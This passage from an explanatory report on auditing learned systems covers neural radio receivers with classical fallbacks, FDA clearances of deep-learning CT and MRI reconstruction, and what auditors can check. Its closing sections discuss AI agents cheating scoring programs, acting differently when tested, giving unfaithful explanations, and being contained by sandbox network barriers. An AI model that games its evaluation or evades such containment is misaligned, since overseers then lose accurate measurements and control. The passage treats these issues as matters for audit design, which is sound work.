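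### What it costs to run both receivers

Elnashar reports that the fallback adds less than 5% to the processing time on both a CPU and a GPU, but his measurements support this only for the CPU.

| Time per slot | CPU | GPU |
|---|---|---|
| DeepRx and decoding | 81.2 ms | 32.6 ms |
| Both receivers, disagreement rule and decoding | 85.1 ms | 46.0 ms |
| Increase | 5% | 41% |

The disagreement rule takes less than 0.2 milliseconds on either machine. Most of the increase comes from the classical receiver, which took 3.7 milliseconds on the CPU and 13.1 on the GPU, where Elnashar attributes the delay to the overhead of many small operations. His totals add the two receivers' times. If they ran simultaneously on separate hardware, the classical one would finish first and the added delay would almost disappear, but the operator would have to pay for that hardware. Both receivers take far longer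 than the one millisecond that a slot lasts, so neither set-up could serve a live network as measured.

Choosing by checksum would be more reliable. The system could decode one receiver's output and, if the checksum fails, decode the other's. It would then lose a block only when both receivers lose it, except in the rare case that a checksum passes by chance. This would handle both extreme scenarios without a threshold. Elnashar rejects the idea for now because a second decoding takes about 9 milliseconds, and leaves a mixed design to future work. By his figures, the worst-case total time would be about 11% longer on the CPU and 18% longer on the GPU than with the disagreement rule.

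The order of the two receivers also matters. Suppose the classical receiver goes first and DeepRx runs only if the checksum fails. On the CPU, the classical receiver and decoder take 12.8 milliseconds, and DeepRx with a second decoding adds 81.2. If the classical receiver loses one block in ten, the average time is

12.8 + 0.1 × 81.2 ≈ 21 ms

This is a quarter of the 85 milliseconds that Elnashar's design needs for every slot. The longest time would still be 94 milliseconds, so this would save computing and energy but wouldn't help a receiver meet a fixed deadline.

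### What a fallback guarantees

For any rule that chooses between the two outputs, the share of blocks lost is at most

(share that the classical receiver loses) + (share in which the network fails and the monitor accepts it)

With three pilot symbols at 8 dB, the first term was close to zero and the monitor determined the result. At 500 Hz, the first term was about 0.95, so the bound guaranteed almost nothing. Elnashar acknowledges that his design protects against silent failure only while the classical receiver remains reliable. An operator therefore needs to monitor the classical method's assumptions too, for example by estimating how fast the channel changes between pilots.

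Always taking the final answer from the classical method makes the guarantee simpler but gives up the network's accuracy. Wang and Sahay (2025) propose this in *A Speculative GLRT-Backed Approach for Robust Deep Learning-Based Array Processing*, for detecting a signal with an antenna array and finding its direction. A network gives a quick answer, which the receiver starts processing immediately. Meanwhile, a slower classical test analyses the same data, and if the two answers disagree, the receiver starts again with the classical one. The network's only benefit is therefore speed, and when the answers disagree, the total delay is longer than with the classical test alone.

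Wang and Sahay designed the system to resist deliberate interference. They prove that a perturbation of limited size changes the covariance of the antenna data by a limited amount, which keeps the classical test stable as long as it avoids dividing by very small values. They also state that the test would break down if an attacker shifted the data away from the distribution it assumes. The fallback's guarantee then no longer holds, even if both methods give the same answer.

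A fallback also needs data that are good enough for the classical method. In Elnashar's test with a delay spread of 30 nanoseconds, DeepRx reached a 10% block error rate at 12.3 dB and the classical receiver at 14.2 dB. If an operator uses this gain to send data at a higher rate or with less power, the classical receiver will lose more than 10% of blocks when it takes over. The phone can resend a lost block at a lower rate. A hospital that has lowered the X-ray dose because it relies on a denoising network can also go back to filtered back projection. However, the image will have the full noise of the low-dose scan, and collecting more data to reduce it would require another scan.

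## What an outside auditor can check, in signal processing and in other learned systems

A hospital or network operator that buys a learned system usually relies on the seller's own tests. How thoroughly an outside auditor can check those tests depends on what the developer provides.

### What to ask for

The table lists what an audit file should contain and the access an auditor needs to check each item.

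| Item | What it should contain | Access needed to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The measure, the pass mark and the population, in plain words | The published text |
| Operating envelope | Every setting and range covered, and which of them the training data contained | Queries and training data |
| Classical comparison | Results of both methods on the same raw data, and how the developer tuned the classical one | Queries to both methods, and records |
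| Proofs | The bound, the set of inputs it covers, and the verification software | Weights |
| Failed tests | Every test run, including those on abandoned versions | Internal records |
| Monitor | Missed failures and false alarms, under conditions that its developers did not use | Queries to the network, the monitor and the fallback separately |
| Re-testing rule | Which changes require which tests | Internal records, and both versions of the system |

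Developers are least likely to volunteer their failed tests, and leaving them out can make the rest of the file misleading. A receiver with a true loss rate of one block in a thousand has a 5% chance of passing 2,995 independent trials without a failure. If the developer repeats the test 20 times with fresh trials, the chance of at least one clean run rises to 64%. A report of that run alone would look the same as a report from a developer who tested once.

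The training data matter because an auditor can't tell from queries whether a condition was unseen in training. For example, a low error rate on an office floor is evidence of how the network will perform in new buildings only if it never trained on recordings from that floor.

### What queries can establish

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of access. With black-box access, the auditor chooses inputs and sees the outputs. White-box access adds the weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to train the system further. Outside-the-box access covers the training data, source code, documentation and internal test results.

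An auditor can determine a linear classical method completely by querying it. If the auditor feeds a 1 into the one-number estimator, it returns 0.909, the number by which it multiplies every input. A linear estimator with 512 inputs takes 512 queries. A network can't be determined this way, and Casper and colleagues argue that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions. The rule of 2,995 trials relies on one such assumption, that future inputs come from the distribution the auditor sampled.

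An auditor can still find many serious faults through queries alone. For example, DeepRx fails with three pilot symbols, and an auditor who knew nothing about its weights could discover this in a few dozen slots if they thought to test that number of pilots.

Access to the weights helps an auditor most in searching for worst-case inputs. An auditor who has them can compute the direction in which the error rises fastest, using only a few times the computation needed to run the network once. The simplest way to find that direction without the weights is to change one input value at a time. DeepRx has 17,472 input values, so each step of the search would take 17,473 queries. Elnashar measured 32.6 milliseconds per slot for DeepRx and decoding on a GPU. At that speed, 100 steps would take about 16 hours for a single received slot. Auditors can use fewer queries by estimating the direction from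 random changes, or by developing the perturbation on a similar network whose weights they do have. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed in this second way, using openly available models.

Querying only the finished product can also hide which part produced the result. Elnashar's combined receiver worked with three pilots even though the DeepRx network inside it failed. An auditor who could query only the combined receiver would credit the network with the classical receiver's result. The same happens with a chatbot when filters on its inputs and outputs block harmful requests that the model itself would have answered.

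*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) emphasizes queries more. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because queries provide evidence of how the specific system behaves in practice. In signal processing, for example, a phone may run a network with rounded weights behind other software, so an auditor who analyses only the original weights is studying a slightly different system. Even an auditor with full access therefore needs to query the product as sold. However, queries can't replace weights for verifying a claim about every input in a set, because the verifier needs the weights to propagate bounds from layer to layer.

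### Giving access without giving the weights away

Companies have a reason to refuse auditors access to their models, since a leak would expose their work to competitors. Casper and colleagues describe ways to reduce the risk. A developer can let auditors run their own programs on its servers without letting them copy the weights. Auditors could write and debug a program on a mock network with the same layers, then send it to the developer to run on the real one.

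A certificate would suit this arrangement well, because the program uses every weight but returns only a bound. Other requests are riskier. Releasing a small subset of the weights is probably harmless, but releasing the products of weights and activations may let someone reconstruct the network. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a procedure for settling disputes over particular requests, and they consider designing a suitable interface an open research problem.

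Auditors can also work at the developer's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities, and financial auditors routinely see confidential accounts under contracts that penalize disclosure. The technical obstacles to auditing a CT denoiser seem smaller than for a large language model, since REDCNN's 1.8 million parameters fit on any laptop. The main obstacle is that nobody requires the maker to let auditors inspect the model.

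### What one FDA clearance discloses

GE's Deep Learning Image Reconstruction shows roughly how much of an audit file becomes public. The FDA cleared it on 12 April 2019, and GE Healthcare (2019) described it as the first deep-learning CT reconstruction to receive this clearance. GE used the 510(k) procedure, in which a maker shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called the predicate. The main predicate was ASiR-V, GE's earlier reconstruction method, which is based on a statistical model of the scanner.

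The public summary, which Innolitics' *Deep Learning Image Reconstruction* reproduces, describes a sound comparison. GE reconstructed identical raw data with both methods, so neither benefited from a higher dose. Phantom tests covered noise, sharpness, streaks, CT number accuracy and the detection of faint targets by a model observer. GE also examined difficult cases with metal objects, movement during the scan or truncated data.

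Nine radiologists then assessed images from 60 past patients, three to each image. They saw the two reconstructions side by side, rated diagnostic quality on a five-point scale, and compared sharpness, noise texture and the evenness of that texture. One radiologist also checked faint and small lesions in the abdomen and pelvis.

The summary gives no numerical results for any of these tests. It states that the results support equivalence and that no test produced an unexpected outcome. It also omits the pass marks and the strength setting GE used for ASiR-V, although that setting affects how much noise the classical images contain.

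The summary's largest gaps concern conditions not seen in training. GE trained the network for one family of scanners, but the summary omits the number of training scans, the patients' ages, the doses, the reconstruction kernels and the fields of view. It also doesn't state whether the 60 test patients were separate from the training patients. The product is for patients of all ages, yet the summary lists no test on children or child-sized phantoms. In the FDA's phantom study, a different denoising network stopped helping on newborn-sized phantoms. The summary doesn't give enough information to tell whether GE's network does better.

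Sixty patients is also a small sample for finding rare failures. If the radiologists found no misleading images, and the patients were a random sample of those scanned in practice, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of misleading images would still be 4.9%. Three readings per image don't lower this limit, because they concern the same 60 patients. If the cases were divided evenly among the three groups of radiologists, who covered different parts of the body, the limit for each part would be 13.9%.

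The summary is a short extract, and the FDA's reviewers see material that the public does not. An outsider can conclude that the FDA accepted GE's evidence, but can't repeat its review.

### How later clearances compare

GE has since obtained further clearances for learned reconstruction, and the public summaries have changed.

| Clearance | What was new | Evidence described |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021, CT | The same network on another scanner | Phantoms, now with tests of children's imaging and low-dose lung screening; 60 patients and nine radiologists |
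| April 2023, CT | A modified network on more scanner families | Phantom tests with four scanner models; no reader study |
| December 2025, MRI | Learned phase correction for images combined from several exposures | Phantoms, six volunteers, artificial objects in four scans, 34 datasets read by one radiologist |
| March 2026, CT | A network that sharpens bone and lung images | Phantoms, an assessment of hallucination risk, a reader study of unstated size |

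The 2021 clearance came closest to a test of unseen conditions. According to Innolitics' copy of that summary, GE moved the network to a different scanner without retraining it, and this change alone required a new submission. The measuring operator and the noise could differ on the new scanner. GE states that noise, sharpness, faint-target detection and artefact suppression were at least as good there as with ASiR-V, but it publishes no figures for this either.

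The FDA (2023) summary has less evidence from patients. GE argued that phantom tests were sufficient because the algorithm was unchanged from the version already cleared for another scanner. Phantom tests can reveal a change in the noise spectrum, but they don't show how a network processes real anatomy on the new machine.

The MRI summary published by FDA (2025) is the most informative. GE inserted small artificial objects into the raw data before reconstruction and measured whether they kept their contrast. This directly tests whether the network removes faint features. The objects kept their contrast and stood out more clearly from the noise. But all four scans were of the brain, whereas the product is intended for all anatomies and ages.

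Another of GE's MRI tests used physics in place of a reference image. Water diffuses freely in the fluid-filled cavities of the brain, so the measured rate of diffusion there should be the same at every setting of the scanner's diffusion weighting. With the earlier version of the product, the measured rate fell significantly as the weighting increased, but with the new version it did not. An auditor could use this kind of check on patients without knowing their true images.

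By March 2026, GE was reporting on hallucinations explicitly. In the summary from FDA (2026), GE states that the sharpening network introduced no spurious structures and that its images correlated strongly with the input and target images at all levels of detail. Like PSNR, a correlation over a whole image can hide a small false lesion. Radiologists also judged that the images contained no unsupported features, which is more relevant, but the summary doesn't include the number of radiologists or patients.

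The predicate for this newest product was also a learned reconstruction method. In 2021 and 2023, GE still compared its network with ASiR-V on the same raw data. If future submissions compare each network only with the previous one, the public record will gradually lose its link to a method with documented assumptions.

### Planned updates to medical devices

Requiring a new clearance after every retraining would discourage improvements, so the FDA lets makers submit a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended modifications and the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and assess their impact. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The maker can then introduce the listed modifications without a new submission for each.

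The FDA first finalised this guidance in December 2024 (King & Spalding, *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*, 2024) and issued the present version in August 2025. Brown and Szewczyk note that the guidance also covers which modifications still require a new submission (*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA as saying that guidance documents create no legally enforceable responsibilities.

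Makers don't have to use such a plan. The GE product cleared in March 2026 has none, according to 510k Database, a private site that compiles FDA records.

An approved plan sets the re-testing rule before anyone has seen the results, which is what an auditor should want. But if the plan lets the maker compare each update only with the previous version and accept a loss of up to 2%, ten updates could reduce performance by 18%. Comparing every update with the original version and with a classical method prevents this. The maker also needs fresh test data from time to time, because developers who see the results on the same test set after every update will gradually fit the network to it.

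A change control plan covers changes that the maker decides on. A hospital can change the conditions without changing the software, for example by starting to scan newborns or switching to a sharper kernel, and someone has to notice those changes too.

### Standards for proofs and for radio equipment

The relevant international standard, ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), gives a methodology for choosing, applying and managing formal methods that prove robustness properties of neural networks. It doesn't limit how large an error a radio receiver or a scanner may make, so a supplier who cites it still has to state the property proved, the set of inputs and the resulting bound. An auditor would have needed the same details for the certified image decoder, whose set of allowed noise left out three in four random noise draws.

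Official approval of radio equipment mostly covers things other than decoding performance. In the United States, for example, the Federal Communications Commission's authorisation mainly concerns interference with other users and exposure to radio waves. Industry tests based on 3GPP's specifications check how well a phone decodes its data, and companies were still negotiating the tests for learned features in 2026.

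The O-RAN ALLIANCE, which operators founded to let equipment from different suppliers work together, also has testing centres. In *Intelligence as a Founding Principle*, Chih-Lin I, Hao Xu and colleagues (2026) cite tests at these centres and commercial deployments as evidence that networks with equipment from several suppliers function. An interoperability test checks whether two products work together, so a receiver could pass one and still fail on a radio channel that was missing from its training data.

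O-RAN's interfaces let an operator register a model, set limits on what it may do, and collect performance measurements from the network. An auditor could use the resulting records to find out which version ran at which site when performance dropped.

But the interfaces don't yet give an auditor of a neural receiver everything they would need. The controller that hosts outside applications reacts within about 10 milliseconds to one second, and it can't obtain the raw received samples from the base station. Without those samples, an auditor can't run a classical receiver on the same data. Chih-Lin I and colleagues describe an interface, still under study, that would let applications inside the base station use local measurements.

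An auditor can keep the amount of data manageable by recording only a sample of the slots. On the link that Elnashar simulated, one slot contains 17,472 numbers. At 16 bits each, recording every slot would produce 280 megabits per second, while recording one slot per second would produce 0.28 megabits per second. A day of sampling at that rate would yield 86,400 slots for a paired comparison, though successive slots from a stationary phone would not be independent.

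### What a language model lacks

Most of the audit file also applies to other learned systems. A developer of a language model can state a claim, withhold test conditions from the training team, keep a record of failed tests and write a re-testing rule. The same numbers of trials apply, as long as each trial ends in a clear pass or fail. But verification in signal processing has four advantages that are often missing when verifying a language model or an agent built on one.

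One advantage of signal processing is a known measurement model, which an engineer can use to list what might differ from the training data. The envelope with 672 settings was large, but its settings could be counted. For a system that answers users' requests, no comparable equation links a request to the right answer, so an auditor has no list of possible changes that is likely to be complete.

Signal processing also has a numerical measure of error and usually a sensible notion of a small change, and certificates and Lipschitz bounds depend on both. In language, one added word can reverse an instruction, as in "do not delete the files", and a good system should then do something entirely different, so it would be wrong to require that small changes in the text cause only small changes in the answer. Casper and colleagues explain that searching for harmful inputs is also harder in language,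 because text consists of separate symbols and an optimiser can't adjust a word by a small amount. Researchers have developed approximations, and some search for changes to the model's internal values instead. Such a search can reveal a weakness, but someone still has to find out whether any real text would trigger it.

In a simulated radio link, the tester chooses the transmitted bits and can therefore generate unlimited test cases with known correct answers. For a programming task, automatic tests can check the program, though a wrong program may pass them. For medical or legal advice, someone qualified has to judge each answer, and experts may disagree.

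The last advantage of signal processing is a working classical alternative, which serves as both a baseline for comparison and a fallback. No classical program can hold an open-ended conversation. An operator of a conversational system can fall back on making it refuse or passing the request to a person, but neither option allows a paired test on every input, and a person can't take over within a millisecond.

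What an auditor can check depends on the task as well as on the type of system. When a language model writes mathematical proofs for a proof-checking program, the program definitively accepts or rejects each one. An auditor has no true image of a living patient to compare with an MRI network's output, and a generative speech enhancer can invent words, much as a chatbot invents facts.

Auditors of language models also need to test whether further training removes a model's safeguards, a test that has little use for a receiver. Developers train language models to withhold harmful knowledge, but Casper and colleagues cite studies in which further training on a small number of examples almost entirely removed such safeguards. An auditor who can train the model further can find out how easily a hidden ability returns, while queries alone may never reveal it.

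### Systems that can react to a test

A receiver with fixed weights computes the same output from the same samples whether or not anyone is testing it, and it can't alter the tester's count of failed blocks. Its developers can still fit it to a published test, for instance by training on the standard channels, but the tester can prevent that by withholding some channels.

An agent may be able to influence its own score. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In June 2026, METR found that its estimate of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR scored cheating.

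Suppose an agent solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, gets past the scoring program on another 20 by cheating, and fails 30. Its success rate is 70% if cheating counts as success, 50% if it counts as failure, and 62.5% if the tester excludes those runs. More trials would make each figure more precise but would not determine which one to report. An auditor should therefore ask for the scoring rule, the number of runs in which the tester found cheating, and the method for finding it. Undetected cheating would raise all three figures.

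Withholding test conditions is also a weaker safeguard for an agent, because an agent that can tell tests from real use may behave differently in each, even when the tasks are new. Asking the agent for its reasons is of limited help. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match the actual computation.

Access to a model's weights partly makes up for the limits of queries. Casper and colleagues discuss how an auditor might check whether a model tailors its answers to the user's politics. Queries can only produce examples in which it does or doesn't. With access to the activations, the auditor can train a simple classifier to predict from them whether the user called themselves liberal or conservative. If the activations don't contain that information, the model can't be using it. But a classifier may be too weak to find information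 that the model does use, so a negative result isn't proof. The auditor should first check that the classifier can find some other fact known to be present. The same method could test whether a model distinguishes evaluations from ordinary use.

### The dispute over proof-based assurance

Some researchers want to rely on proofs because tests of advanced AI are hard to interpret. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, and others can check this proof.

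The radio image decoder is a small example with all three. Its world model is the channel equation with its limits on phase error and noise, its specification is a limit on the average pixel error, and its verifier is bound propagation.

A proof covers every case the world model allows, including those a clever opponent might choose. Testing alone can't demonstrate the very low failure rates that a dangerous system would need, as Butler and Finelli showed for life-critical software. A proof also holds whether or not the system can recognise a test.

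Andrew Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a proof is about symbols, whereas the harms people fear from AI occur in a physical world that nobody can model precisely enough, which limits what formal verification can show. To prove that a DNA synthesis machine never makes anything dangerous, for instance, we would need to model what the molecules do inside a human body. He also points out that a proof about a physical device is worth little unless someone keeps checking that the device still matches its description.

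Signal processing gives Dickson's objection some support, even though its world models are among the simplest. Le and colleagues' proof was sound, but its assumptions about amplitude and phase didn't cover everything that could happen on a real link.

Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the framework, answered Dickson and other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She argues that the framework's guarantees were always relative to a model, which need not describe the whole world. The model can be deliberately cautious and allow for more possibilities than will actually occur. Engineers already certify aircraft and bridges with imperfect models and safety margins.

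This defence works only if the bound remains useful after the added caution. For the image decoder at high SNR, covering 99% of noise draws would loosen the bound by only about 3 dB. At an SNR of 10 dB, the bound was useless even without the extra caution. An engineer can measure noise and phase errors and set limits accordingly, but nobody knows how to set comparable limits on how a persuasive message affects its readers. A world model cautious enough to include every possible reaction would probably make it impossible to prove anything useful about the system that wrote the message.

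Proofs look more feasible for narrow barriers around an AI system. An operator could prove that an agent can't send data outside a test environment by analyzing the small program that controls network access, without analyzing the agent's weights. The proof's world model would have to describe the computer, but not the agent's motives or its users. Dickson's objection would still apply to whatever that description omits, such as a hardware fault or a forgotten second connection. An auditor can look for such omissions by searching the machine for other routes out, which requires access to the installation as well as the proof.
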